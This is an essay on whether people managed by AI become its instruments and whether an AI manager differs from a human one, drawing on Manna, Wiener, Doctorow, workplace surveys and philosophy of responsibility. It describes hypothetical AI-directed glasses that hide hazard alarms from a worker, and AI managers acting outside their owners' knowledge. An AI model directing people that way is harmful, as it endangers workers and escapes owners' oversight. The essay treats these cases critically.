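# People who take orders from an AI: whether they become its instruments, and whether an AI manager differs from a human one

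## The two views of people who take orders from an AI

Many people already take instructions from software at work. Ride-hailing companies use it to send drivers to passengers, and warehouses use it to set how fast people pick goods off shelves. This is usually called algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline work on behalf of a firm run by people. In 2026, language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) began to hire and manage people.

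There are two common views of people who take orders from an AI. The instrument view is that they are only the AI's sensors and actuators, so their actions are the AI's actions. An actuator is the part of a control system that turns a signal into physical movement, and it makes no decisions of its own. The substitution view is that replacing a human manager with an AI changes little of importance if all else stays the same.

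A supervisor in a fast-food restaurant tells an employee, Jane, to close her register once she has served her customer and then clean the women's restroom. Jane closes the register and fetches the mop. If a program on a PC in the back of the restaurant replaced the supervisor and gave Jane the same instruction through a headset, she would do the same. The floor would be just as clean, and she would earn the same for the hour.

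The headset half of this scene comes from Marshall Brain's story *Manna*, in which a restaurant chain replaces its store managers with such a program. His character Jane gets much more detailed orders than a supervisor would give: put the warning cone outside the door, block the door open, get the bucket and mop from the closet. After each step she says "OK" and gets the next one. Part of this now exists. In February 2026, Burger King was testing headsets built on OpenAI's technology (Durbin, 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*). They can recite recipes, alert managers when stock runs low and track how friendly employees are to customers. Unlike Brain's restaurant, Burger King still has managers.

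### The two arguments

Written out in steps, the instrument view goes like this:

1. A person who carries out an AI's instructions supplies only perception and movement.
2. Whoever sets the goal of an act, and the steps towards it, is the author of the act.
3. The AI sets the goal and the steps.
4. So the AI is the author of what the person does, and the person is a part of the machine.

Premise 1 is a factual claim, and how true it is depends on how much discretion the job involves. Discretion is the part of a worker's conduct that an instruction leaves to her own observation and judgement. "Clean the restroom" leaves Jane to decide where to start, what counts as clean and whether to let a desperate customer in first. "Put the cone outside the door" leaves her very little to decide, though she still has to find a spot where people won't trip over it. The argument gets stronger as the worker's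 discretion shrinks.

Premise 2 is philosophical, and its problem is that it isn't specific to AI. If setting the goal and the steps is enough for authorship, then a human supervisor who talked Jane through the same steps was also the author, and Jane was already an instrument before the headsets arrived. A defender of the instrument view has to either accept that or identify something specific to AI that makes a subordinate an instrument.

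The substitution view starts from the opposite end:

1. A worker under a human manager is not that manager's instrument.
2. Putting an AI in the manager's place leaves the task, the pay, the sanctions and the freedom to quit as they were.
3. Whether a worker is an instrument, and whether anything important has changed, depends on those things and not on what kind of thing issues the orders.
4. So a worker under an AI manager is not an instrument either, and nothing important has changed.

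The conclusion does not follow without premise 3, which is easy to leave out. Premise 2 is true of Jane only because the example makes it true. In an actual company, premise 2 is a prediction about what the owners will do once they have the software.

Both views could also be wrong, so showing that Jane is not an instrument does not show that nothing has changed. She might still act for her own reasons but lose something that matters when the supervisor goes, such as someone to complain to.

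### Where the instrument view comes from

The idea behind the instrument view, that people can become the limbs of a machine, is older than computers. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named the science of control and communication "cybernetics", found it in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In the retelling in Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Butler's machines cannot act by themselves and conquer mankind by using men as their "subordinate organs". Wiener liked the warning but told readers not to take it too seriously, since nobody in Butler's day understood how automata behave and the lines were figures of speech.

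Wiener worried about the people behind the machine. A Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had reviewed his earlier book in *Le Monde* in 1948 and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a device that would collect data on production, markets and opinion and compute the state's best move. Wiener replied that no such machine would take control of humanity, because it was far too crude. He thought the danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use it to increase their control over everyone else. Applied to Jane, this view contradicts premise 3, because it implies that the goal belongs to whoever installed the program. But Wiener was confident partly because the machines of his time were weak, and that reason does not automatically apply to a language model that plans a week's work.

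In *Manna*, the narrator's father voices the instrument view. The narrator is fifteen and works at the first restaurant to get the program. When he explains how it talks him through emptying a trash can, bag by bag, his father replies, "You are the eyes and hands for this robot." The father adds that it is all so that the chain's founder can make $20 million a year, so he blames both the computer and the owner. The son finds the job easier than before. He says that the program never yelled at anyone and that a shift went by quickly on autopilot, though the first minutes without the headset were disorienting. The program also replaces human managers. The chain keeps its burger flippers but cuts more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers, which saves it nearly $100 million a year.

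Cory Doctorow, another science fiction writer, calls such a worker a reverse centaur. In automation theory, a centaur is a person helped by a machine, like a chess grandmaster who plays with a program. In *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI*, a 2021 post on his blog Pluralistic, Doctorow reversed the term to describe a system in which the machine uses the human for support. His main example was the automated warehouse, where robots carry the loads and cover the distances, and people do the picking, which robots do badly. He quoted figures from the journalist Sarah O'Connor showing that the average worker picks roughly 100 items an hour when walking and more than 300 in the automated system. In a December 2025 speech, published on Pluralistic as *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*, he described the Amazon delivery driver, who sits among cameras that track the driver's eyes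 and mouth, and whom he called "a peripheral for a van".

Doctorow blames this on power, although it sounds like the strongest form of the instrument view. "The problem here isn't automation, it's power," he wrote in the 2021 post, and he said the difference between the good and bad versions was whether the workers have a union. The footage from the van's cameras goes to a boss. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, cites a contrast from his 2026 book that supports the same explanation. Doctorow loves his car's lane-departure warning and counts himself a centaur because he can turn it off whenever he likes. The van driver is his opposite case. If being able to turn the system off is what separates the two, then many people with human bosses are reverse centaurs as well, since they can't stop a foreman from supervising them whenever they like.

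AI researchers have offered a version that is about robotics. In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Patel interviewed Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic in 2025, and Bricken brought up Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines find reasoning easier than the motor skills people take for granted. He said the extreme case is a future in which AIs can do everything except physical work. People, whom he called "human meat robots", would wear earphones and glasses while an AI watched through cameras, told them what to do and drew a box around the thing to pick up.

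Douglas immediately added that he was not claiming AIs would want this, only that physical dexterity might be the most valuable thing people had left to sell. He also thought the paradox "a little bit fake", because robots lag for lack of data. The internet holds vast amounts of code but no comparable record of human movement, so he thought the phase might last a decade, though a terrible one. Patel objected that the average person might end up better off, because wages rise when people's labour complements something very valuable. That may be right, but it would support premise 2 of the substitution view only if pay were all that mattered, and highly paid people can still be used merely for their hands.

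In Bricken's picture, these people are hired because they can do what no robot can, such as opening a door or gripping an awkward object. The box on the glasses marks the object, and the wearer does the rest. That may take a decision or only very good movement, but either way the wearer contributes more than the word "actuator" suggests.

The same problem arises when people observe the physical world for an AI. Umang Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI at Cambridge, describes this in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* (2026). AI agents, programs that carry out errands on a computer, get stuck whenever they need information about the physical world, so they request it from a person. Bhatt calls this a "Human API", after the interfaces through which one program requests something from another. An insurer's AI agent, for example, can start a claim, but the driver has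 to photograph the dent. Bhatt contrasts a clinician who signs off on a treatment plan, and so exercises authority, with one who only checks for a fever when prompted and "is functioning as a thermometer".

The comparison is good because both clinicians are human and deal with an AI, and only the amount of judgement differs. Some of Bhatt's other cases are weaker. One user's agent reportedly called more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients, and Bhatt counts every employee who answered as a sensor in a survey. The employees did not agree to that, but customers call restaurants with such questions every day, and nobody thinks this turns the employees into instruments.

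### Firms as machines

Companies and government offices directed people in much this way long before software could. Head office divides the work into steps and writes them in a manual. Supervisors make sure staff follow the manual, and senior managers check on the supervisors. Very few people in the chain have any say over the goal. If ordinary employment works like this, an AI manager replaces one part of an existing system, and the workers under it may notice only that their instructions come from a different source.

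Wiener made the central claim of this argument in the most quoted passage on the subject. When an organisation uses people "as cogs and levers and rods", he wrote, it matters little that their raw material is flesh and blood. A person used as an element in a machine "is in fact an element in the machine". The machines he meant were bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations. The first edition of his book was openly a protest against organisations in which all orders come from above and none return.

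In the second chapter of Brain's *Manna*, for example, the program dismisses an employee for being late a third time, under paragraph 12.1 of the employee manual. Nothing in the manual depends on AI, and a human manager could have used it to fire him too.

The argument from firms does support "nothing changes", but it contradicts premise 1 of the substitution view, that workers under human managers are not instruments, because it claims that many of them are. Someone who wants to reassure people about AI managers therefore cannot use both. If ordinary employment respects workers, it remains to be shown that employment under an AI would too. But if workers are already treated as parts, as Wiener would have said they are, and meant as an accusation, it is no comfort that an AI treats them the same way.

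The argument also seems too sweeping as a description of work. Some jobs consist entirely of following a manual, but a nurse or an electrician in a large organisation uses judgement and is not a rod or a lever. Even in a burger restaurant, a decent shift manager bends the rules for someone whose bus was late. The argument fits the most tightly scripted jobs, which are also the jobs where software managers have spread furthest in Brain's story. The Burger King test concerns the same kind of work.

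### Three arrangements

Discussions of the subject tend to treat cases as alike even when they differ in who gives the orders and for whom. The word "principal" helps to distinguish them, and means the person or body that someone else acts for and takes direction from.

Under algorithmic management, the principal is a firm, and people in the firm decide how the software treats the workers. Examples include the Amazon van, the robot-paced warehouse and the Burger King headset. The substitution view hardly applies to these cases, because the human managers are still there and now have a tool that watches and measures the workers.

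An AI manager is an AI system that decides what employees do day to day, inside a firm that people own and answer for. The substitution view was made for this arrangement. Brain's program is the fictional example, and the company Andon Labs has put a language model in charge of a real shop. The principal is still a firm, but its owners may not know on a given morning what the staff have been told to do, or why. Wiener partly anticipated this when he distinguished a decision-making machine that cannot learn, which will be completely literal-minded, from one that can, which "will in no way be obliged" to decide as its owners would have done.

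An AI client is an AI agent with a budget that hires people task by task. RentAHuman, a start-up, lets agents book people for errands such as photographing a building. Brain had imagined something similar: his program decides that the parking lot needs new stripes, collects bids over the internet, checks references, picks a contractor and pays a deposit, all in under ten seconds. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, was an early precursor of real AI clients. IEEE Spectrum traces it to a patent by an Amazon manager, Venky Harinarayan, for a "hybrid machine/human computing arrangement". A central computer could divide Amazon's site into small sections, such as 100 pages of can openers, and send each one to a person who looked for duplicates. Amazon had chosen that task and the computer only distributed it, whereas an AI client may also have chosen the errand,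 and the person who does it may never find out who the principal is.

An AI client replaces a customer rather than a manager, so there is no earlier human manager to compare it with. Workers have never had much job security or much of a grievance procedure when dealing with customers. Bhatt therefore asks for some basic protections: workers should know that an AI agent is directing them, have a minimum rate of pay, and be able to refuse unsafe or intrusive tasks.

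### What has to stay the same

The substitution view depends on the phrase "while all else stays the same", so the way to test it is to spell out what "all else" includes. The task, the pay, the sanctions and the freedom to quit are already in premise 2. Five further things belong with them:

- the worker's discretion
- the way the manager treats the worker
- contestability, which is the worker's practical ability to learn the reasons for a decision, dispute it and have it changed
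- a person who answers for the orders
- the manager's dependence on the worker's consent

If one of these changes only because the manager is an AI, that counts against the substitution view. If the company could have made the same change with human supervisors, the complaint is against the company. *Manna* is useful for testing this because Brain changes all five, but a story can show only what might happen.

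Discretion seems the hardest to keep constant. A human manager with dozens of employees cannot dictate every step to each of them, but a program can do so at almost no extra cost, and it can also time the steps. In a later version of Brain's program, a worker hears that cleaning the restroom took 4 minutes 10 seconds, against an industry average of 3 minutes 30 seconds. The task is still called "clean the restroom", but it has changed because the worker has less discretion over how to do it.

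An AI manager could treat workers better or worse than a human one would. Unlike some human managers, Brain's program does not shout or flirt with the girls on the staff. But at a giant discount store, it routes workers through the aisles so that they never meet a colleague during a whole shift.

The man whom the program fires for lateness is told why, in three pages that he must confirm paragraph by paragraph, but he has nobody to contest the decision with. The security guards say nothing, and the voice in his headset instructs him to speak to no one. The chain's rich founder can still be blamed or sued, but nobody in the building gave the order. Wiener warned people in the founder's position that a man who throws his responsibility onto a machine will find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind".

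The remaining issue is consent. A human manager who drives the staff away has no one to open the restaurant, and most managers know it. In Brain's second chapter, the programs at different companies share performance records, so a worker dismissed by one company can hardly find a job at another. The program calls people at home to ask whether they can "help", meaning within ten minutes, and those who say no too often lose their jobs. Workers are still free to quit, but they gain nothing by it because the next employer uses the same software and pays the same minimum wage. Employers with human managers could circulate a blacklist too, but it would be slower and would miss people, whereas Brain's program manages about half of the workers in the United States. If only one restaurant uses the headsets, premise 2 may well be true, and workers may be as free to quit as before. The premise becomes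 less true with each additional employer that installs the same system, and comparing one human manager with one AI won't show this.

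## How software directs a person's work

Many employers already use software to direct workers, although the number depends on what counts as such software. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries. A firm counted as a user if it had at least one of 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. By this measure, 90% of firms in the United States were users, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The OECD attributes the high rates to its broad definition, which includes programs that only draw up the weekly rota and need not involve AI. However, more than three-quarters of the US managers reported that their firms used ten or more of the 15 tools.

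Surveys of workers produce much lower figures than surveys of firms. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, draws on the agency's 2024 survey. It reports that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of employees in the EU, allocates tasks to 18% and sets the hours of 10%. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) found that 24% of workers get their schedules automatically and 21% get their tasks that way. The Centre, which does research for the European Commission, surveyed 70,316 people, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. The gap between firms and workers is not surprising, because a firm counts as a user even if its software directs only a few of its staff.

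Jane's headset would put her among the 7% of EU workers who, the Joint Research Centre estimates, are under both physical monitoring (such as by cameras, sensors or GPS) and automated direction. People who work through online platforms are watched far more closely. In the survey behind Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, three-quarters of them reported constant time tracking and half reported screen surveillance.

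### The loop

A system that directs someone's work repeats five steps:

1. It senses where the worker is and what she has done.
2. It chooses what she should do next.
3. It gives her the instruction.
4. It verifies the result.
5. It rewards or penalises her through pay, ratings or access to more work.

A human supervisor follows the same steps, usually without thinking of them as a procedure. Each step can fail in its own way, and a mistake early in the loop tends to affect everything after it.

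*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews the research on how employers use software to control workers, and its examples of sensing equipment include cameras, microphones and the motion sensors in phones. Trucking companies record a driver's speed, location, braking, lane departures and idling time. But the most common methods in the EU are much simpler. The Joint Research Centre found that 37% of workers have their hours recorded automatically and 36% use cards that track when they enter and leave, while cameras monitor the activities of 14%. Where there is no sensor, the worker supplies the data by pressing "done" or sending a photograph, like the driver with the dented car in Bhatt's example.

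A sensor reading rarely shows why something happened. A truck idles in the same way whether its driver is wasting time or waiting for a loading dock to open. A supervisor could ask the driver for the reason, but software could do so only if someone has built it to. Kellogg and colleagues point out that workers who don't know what data a company holds about them can't correct the mistakes in it.

Software can be better than any supervisor at choosing the next task. Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, had an algorithm analyse its messages to decide which ones the volunteers should answer first. The word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict that someone needed emergency help. The charity moved messages with that word up the queue, and the response time for high-risk texters fell from 120 seconds to 39.

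But the choice is only as good as the goal behind it. A hospital in the same review used an algorithm to restrict when pharmacy assistants could load stock into a robot, so that patients waiting for prescriptions came first. The patients benefited, but the assistants had to work harder, and the algorithm apparently gave their workload little weight. The hospital may have been right to put patients first, but the decision was the hospital's, and a human manager with the same priorities could have made it.

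An instruction from software may be an order, a suggestion or a list of choices with some left out. Uber nudged drivers to go home when three passengers in a row had reported feeling unsafe. It also let drivers accept or decline each ride but hid the passenger's destination until they had accepted, which made it hard to judge whether the trip was worth taking.

Instructions also fail when workers don't believe them. At a telecommunications company, a machine-learning model recommended which customers the salespeople should approach. The salespeople couldn't see the reasons for the recommendations, which often contradicted their own judgement, and their income depended on commission. So they pretended to comply and carried on as before. The company eventually fired many of them. A system that recorded only whether the salespeople had opened the recommendations would not have shown that they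 were ignoring them.

Verification is probably the weakest step. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed the evidence on AI agents up to August 2026 and found that what agents can do is much better documented than how anyone confirms they did it properly. They argue that a check has to compare the observed state of the world with the goal, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded isn't enough. Their review is mainly about agents that act through software, robots and laboratory equipment. An agent that acts through a person often can't observe the result independently and has to rely on that person's report. For example, a photograph of a clean restroom floor doesn't show the cubicle behind the camera, and it may have been taken the day before.

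Many platforms have customers check the work by rating the worker. Customers at least see the result, but Kellogg and colleagues cite studies showing that they discriminate between workers. Nobody holds customers accountable for their ratings, as a company might hold a manager accountable for an appraisal.

In the last step, the software rewards or penalises workers based on the earlier steps. Care.com, a website for finding carers, displayed people more prominently if they kept a high star rating and answered 75% of their messages within 24 hours. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, closed the accounts of people who kept submitting proposals without winning any projects. Conventional firms are more cautious. Across the countries in the OECD survey, 23% used software to reward good performance and 14% used it to sanction poor performance. Errors in the earlier steps also affect these rewards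 and penalties. If a platform bars everyone below a fixed rating, one unfair review can cost a worker her income that week, even if the other four steps worked perfectly.

### A shift in a warehouse

In warehouse picking, the loop takes only seconds. A picker takes the items that customers have ordered off the shelves. Sarah O'Connor reported rates of 100 items an hour on foot and 300 with robots that save the picker the walking, which works out to 36 seconds per item on foot and 12 with robots. In an eight-hour shift with an hour of breaks, a picker working at those rates would pick about 700 items on foot or 2,100 with robots. The rest of this example combines practices from different warehouses, so no single employer necessarily uses all of them.

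A warehouse worker starts by scanning in, and the system records whether she is late. It then chooses an item from the waiting orders and shows her where it is. She couldn't easily find it herself. Older warehouses kept similar goods together, so a worker who knew the categories could guess where to look. Amazon instead used a "chaotic storage" algorithm that put goods wherever there was space. This was efficient, but Kellogg and colleagues note that workers had no way to find anything when the algorithm broke down.

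When the picker scans the item, the system confirms that it is the right one and measures the time since her last scan. The system can't detect whether the kettle inside the box is broken.

A picker reaches into a bin, finds that the item isn't there, and spends a minute looking for it. At 12 seconds per item, she loses five picks in that minute, whereas at the slower walking pace she would have lost fewer than two. At one large fulfilment company, a handheld scanner recorded searches through bins that didn't contain the right item and used them, along with lateness, to calculate each worker's score. The picker's scanner recorded the search even if the person who stocked the shelf had made the mistake.

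Workers and managers at that company could see throughout the day whether they were meeting their targets. If a worker's score stayed lower than expected, the system alerted a manager, who was supposed to redirect the worker. Because a person handled the consequences, at least at first, the picker could mention the empty bin if the manager had time to listen.

Small time savings add up to large sums when thousands of people do the same job. The delivery company UPS worked out that saving each driver one minute a day could save it almost $15 million. Cutting one keystroke per driver per day saved $100,000 over a year.

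### The six functions

Kellogg and colleagues divide what employers do with such software into six functions, two for each of the three means of control that Edwards described in 1979: direction, evaluation and discipline. Employers direct workers by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding. A human foreman does some version of all six, so the useful comparison is how much of each he could do without software.

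| Function | A human foreman can | It takes software to |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting | Offer a worker only two of the open shifts | Change what each worker can see from moment to moment, without her noticing |
| Recommending | Give advice from experience | Find patterns in data that nobody had spotted, like the one with "ibuprofen" |
| Recording | Time one or two people with a stopwatch | Log every movement of every worker, all day |
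| Rating | Write an appraisal from what he has seen | Keep a running score from thousands of customers, or predict who is about to quit |
| Replacing | Fire someone and hire the next applicant | Lock a worker out automatically and recruit a substitute from anywhere in the world |
| Rewarding | Hand out praise and good shifts | Reward each action as it happens, often with points as in a game |

Most entries in the last column differ from the foreman's version in scale, speed or secrecy. A factory owner could have recorded workers almost constantly by hiring a foreman for each one, but the foremen would have cost more than they saved.

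In some ways, software that directs work is more like an assembly line than a foreman. The line set the pace and order of tasks without anyone giving instructions, and Edwards wrote that the worker became "nearly as much locked in place as the machinery". But an assembly line treats everyone on it alike, while software can offer one worker a bonus, hide a job from another and lock out a third. The line's speed is also obvious to everyone who works there, whereas the way software directs work can be secret. A foreman can usually explain his decisions, even if he refuses to, but when software uses machine learning, even the manager may be unable to work out why it recommended something.

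Software can also extend these functions beyond the working day. Some employers have given staff wearable devices that reward them for exercise and sleep, though a human manager would soon get in trouble for visiting employees at home to check when they went to bed.

### Jobs, tasks and movements

An instruction can cover a whole job ("look after the warehouse's returns this week"), a single task ("pick the kettle from bin 14") or a single movement ("reach up and to the left"). Narrower instructions usually leave the worker less discretion. Jane's supervisor gave her tasks, while the headset in *Manna* gave instructions closer to single movements.

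Directing work through software gets harder as the instructions get more detailed. If the software assigns a whole job, someone can check the result days later, but if it directs each movement, it has to track the worker's hands, choose the next movement and send the instruction before she has to wait for it. This requires more sensors and creates more opportunities for error.

Directing a worker movement by movement also loses her help in catching mistakes. A picker who knows she is looking for a kettle will notice that the box says "toaster". If she is told only to take the box from the lit bin, she has no reason to object. This seems to me the best practical argument against directing people this way, because it applies even to an employer who cares only about output.

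In *The Shadow Boss*, Lee (2026) imagines an AI agent that hires someone and directs her through smart glasses, which show arrows on the pavement and instructions such as "turn valve exactly 45°". Lee constructed eight scenarios, starting from the errand start-up RentAHuman. The paper contains no experiment and no data on workers in such jobs, and Lee describes its claims about harm to workers' minds as hypotheses that nobody can yet test.

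In the first scenario, a pedestrian sees an offer of $2.10 to pick up a package and carry it 200 metres to a bench. She never learns who sent it or what is in it. In another, a warehouse worker follows arrows in his glasses for several years, at work and at home, until he can't find the bread in a supermarket when the glasses fail. In the most alarming scenario, a chemical plant offers a gig worker $2,000 for a ten-minute job in which he enters a room, turns a valve and leaves. His glasses mute the hazard signs and flashing alarms so that he concentrates on the valve, and years later he becomes seriously ill.

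Lee calls this last technique diminished reality, which means removing things from what the wearer sees. Jane, who gets her instructions through a headset, can look at a wet floor and decide that an instruction is wrong. If a worker's glasses hid the wet floor, she would lack the evidence she needs to disagree, and the one person in the room who might have reported the danger to the system wouldn't know about it.

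The scenarios have some factual basis. Warehouses already use glasses that guide pickers with visual cues, and Lee says these reduce the job to following arrows and scanning barcodes. But the scenarios also assume that the glasses always track the wearer's exact location and that the agents are highly competent. Real glasses would lose track of people, and a person who smells chlorine can take the glasses off. Lee's proposals are more convincing than the scenarios. Lee proposes that glasses be unable to hide safety colours and hazard symbols, that workers be able to find out why they are doing a task, and that guidance fade as they learn the job. The first proposal would be worth adopting even if no company ever hid a sign on purpose.

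### How much more could directed workers produce?

Employers will put up with a lot of faults in the loop if the gains are large enough. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the organisation Forethought, estimate that AI direction of human workers could increase physical output about tenfold. They imagine manual workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones while an AI watches, advises each of them in real time, improves whole factories and coordinates large projects. This would be the first stage of a much bigger industrial expansion, before robots take over the physical work. The estimate multiplies three factors:

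- about 2x from more productive workers
- about 3x from better-run organisations
- about 2x from more people doing manual work

The product is 12, which they round to about 10.

The first factor assumes that AI could bring the average worker close to the level of the best. Labourers in the United States earn between $13 and $26 an hour, a twofold range. Studies of output within a single firm suggest that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. One, mostly of manual jobs, found that a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. If performance follows a normal curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean would produce 1.6 times the average, and only about one worker in 740 reaches that level. A similar study puts this figure at 1.9.

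For the second factor, Davidson and Hadshar use three papers on productivity differences between firms, which imply that a firm two standard deviations better would produce between 1.7 and 3.7 times as much. They stop at two standard deviations here because a firm's productivity depends partly on its equipment, which AI advice can't quickly improve. The third factor isn't based on a study. They assume that AI will take over office work, that many of the people who did it will switch to manual jobs, and that this "could easily be another 2X".

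Davidson and Hadshar call their note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They are also uncertain how large these gains would be. They claim only that higher productivity will be possible, and say it might mean less freedom.

I think the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, although, as they point out, AI might push some workers beyond today's best. The best workers are better partly because they are stronger, more dexterous or more motivated, and an earpiece can't supply much of that. Wages are also a poor guide, since a labourer in an expensive city earns more for the same work. Multiplying the first two factors probably counts some of the gain twice, since well-run firms are productive partly because they hire and train good workers.

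The third factor is the weakest. Twice as many people don't produce twice as much unless they also have twice as many tools, materials and places to work. A second picker at the same station would mostly get in the way. This factor also has little to do with direction, because output would rise for the same reason if the former office workers had human supervisors.

Modest changes in the assumptions change the total a great deal. With 1.5x for workers, 1.7x for firms and no extra labour, the total is about 2.5x. With 2x, 3.7x and a doubled workforce, it is nearly 15x. Even 2.5x would be an enormous gain by the standards of ordinary management. Achieving it would still require workers to follow the advice, which the telecommunications salespeople did not do.

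The warehouse figures are another reason for caution. Robots had taken over the walking, so better instructions can't be the cause of most of the threefold increase. Davidson and Hadshar's first stage is supposed to work without new robots.

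## Whether a directed person still acts as an agent

The instrument view depends on its first premise, that a person who carries out an AI's instructions supplies only perception and movement. The telecommunications salespeople who pretended to follow their software clearly supplied more. But most workers do what the system tells them most of the time, and nobody could tell how much judgement Jane was using by watching her mop a floor.

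### How much an instruction leaves open

A simple model makes the difference between Jane and an actuator easier to see. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. An actuator receives a signal, U, and its output, Y, depends on nothing else:

Y = f(U)

A worker also receives an instruction, U, but her action depends on what she sees, O, and what she values, V, as well:

Y = g(U, O, V)

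Her discretion is the amount that O and V add to our knowledge of Y once we already know U. Information theory has a standard quantity for this, called conditional mutual information:

I(Y; O,V | U) = H(Y | U) − H(Y | U, O, V)

H is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term is how unsure we are about what the worker will do when we know only her instruction. The second is how unsure we would still be if we also knew everything she sees and values, because her hand might slip, for example. We subtract the second term so that clumsiness doesn't count as discretion.

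Suppose the instruction is "restock the shelf". The worker could do it in eight equally likely sequences, and she chooses one by looking at where the gaps are. Her discretion is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

Now suppose the instruction is "take one item from bin 12". She takes it 99% of the time and refuses 1% of the time for a good reason, such as a leaking box. Her discretion is:

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 = 0.08 bits

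An actuator would score zero, so the picker seems to be almost an actuator, with about a thirty-seventh of the other worker's discretion.

This is misleading because the measure averages over all the times she gets the instruction and ignores what is at stake. Suppose restocking the shelf in a bad order wastes 10 cents of time, whereas shipping a leaking box of drain cleaner costs $500. At 2,100 items a shift, the picker would refuse 21 times a day. Her refusals would save an average of $5 per instruction, 50 times as much as the other worker could save by choosing the best order.

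The measure also records only behavior that varies. A picker who would refuse any dangerous order but never receives one scores zero, the same as a robot arm. A warehouse robot that steers around obstacles scores above zero, because its path depends on its sensor readings as well as its instructions. So the score alone doesn't prove that someone is an instrument or that something is a person.

The formula does not represent who gives the order. If Jane would respond to the headset exactly as she does to her supervisor, she has the same discretion under both. This result agrees with the substitution view, but only because the model leaves out everything else about the relationship.

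### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer a better way to deal with the picker who never gets a dangerous order. They argue that people are morally responsible for an act if they have "guidance control" over it, which means that the process leading to the act responds to reasons and is their own.

To respond to reasons, in their sense, a person must recognise a sensible range of reasons for acting differently, and there must be at least one possible situation in which she would act on such a reason. She doesn't need to have been able to act differently on the actual occasion. Guidance control therefore depends on what she would do in possible situations, regardless of how often they arise.

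Jane passes this test. She understands that a customer collapsing is a reason to stop mopping and that a boring shift is a much weaker one. If the fire alarm went off, she would leave, whatever instructions came through the headset. She therefore has guidance control even if she mops floors for ten years without disobeying.

A defender of the instrument view could reply that this standard is too weak, because someone who would stop only for a fire has very little control over her working day. She does have little control, but Fischer and Ravizza were explaining responsibility, and a person can be responsible for what she does in a job that gives her no freedom worth having. Their account also creates a problem for premise 2 of the instrument view, that whoever sets the goal and the steps is the author of the act. If one person plans a burglary and another carries it out, both are responsible.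 Likewise, even if an AI could be an author of Jane's mopping, Jane could be one too.

The requirement that the process be the person's own is harder to meet. For Fischer and Ravizza, people make it their own partly by coming to see themselves as agents whose choices affect the world, and as fair targets for praise and blame. Someone who has spent years following arrows, like the warehouse worker in Lee's scenario, might gradually stop seeing himself that way. By contrast, Lee's chemical plant worker, whose glasses hide an alarm, can still respond to reasons. He isn't an instrument, but whoever hid the alarm has used him as one by keeping the most important reason from him.

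### When obeying makes sense

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that following instructions without weighing them up can be a good use of one's judgement. According to his "normal justification thesis", an authority is legitimate if people would probably act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A directive from such an authority replaces their own weighing of those reasons, because if they treated it as one more consideration, their mistakes in weighing would affect the decision again.

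At Crisis Text Line, for example, a volunteer who trusted her own sense of urgency would probably have answered messages containing "suicide" before those containing "ibuprofen", and some people in greater danger would have waited longer. Volunteers had good reason to answer messages in the order the algorithm gave them and no reason to reconsider each one, and they used their own judgement in deciding to trust that order.

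The thesis, as stated, does not require the authority to be human. An AI could meet it for some tasks and workers but not others, since Raz thought authority could vary by task and person. For example, a new picker has more reason to follow the suggested route than one who has worked in the building for ten years.

But Raz's other conditions cause more difficulty. Directives should reflect the reasons that apply to the people who receive them, whereas a company usually designs its software around its own goals. The hospital's pharmacy assistants had reason to care about their own workload as well as about patients, but the algorithm apparently gave workload little weight. Raz also accepted that in some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than getting the right answer. An employer's wearable device might therefore have no authority over an employee's bedtime, even if it calculated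 the best time exactly.

He also held that a directive must at least be presentable as someone's view of what its recipients ought to do. Whether a language model has views is debatable. An owner could meet this requirement by adopting the model's instructions as his own, though that is less plausible if he never reads them.

Human managers can fail most of these tests too. A supervisor who plans badly, or cares only about his bonus, gives his staff no more reason to trust his judgement than a bad program does. Raz's account therefore supports a limited form of the substitution view, in which the quality of the instructions matters more than their source. It doesn't imply that existing AI managers are good enough, and a worker who can't check a system's record may have no way to tell whether one is.

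### Being able to answer back

Stephen Darwall, another philosopher, thinks Raz's account leaves out something essential. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he describes authority as a relation between people who can make demands of each other and hold each other to account. You may have excellent reason to follow a satnav, but you don't wrong it or owe it an explanation if you ignore its directions.

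In one of his examples, a man is standing on your foot. You could tell him that you are in pain, which gives him a reason to move, as it would give anyone a reason to help. Or you could demand that he get off. In demanding this, you assume that you have the standing to make the demand and that he can recognise it and act on it.

The practice of disciplining workers counts against the instrument view. When a company disciplines Jane for ignoring an instruction, it assumes that she could have accepted the instruction and chose not to, which it would not assume about a motor.

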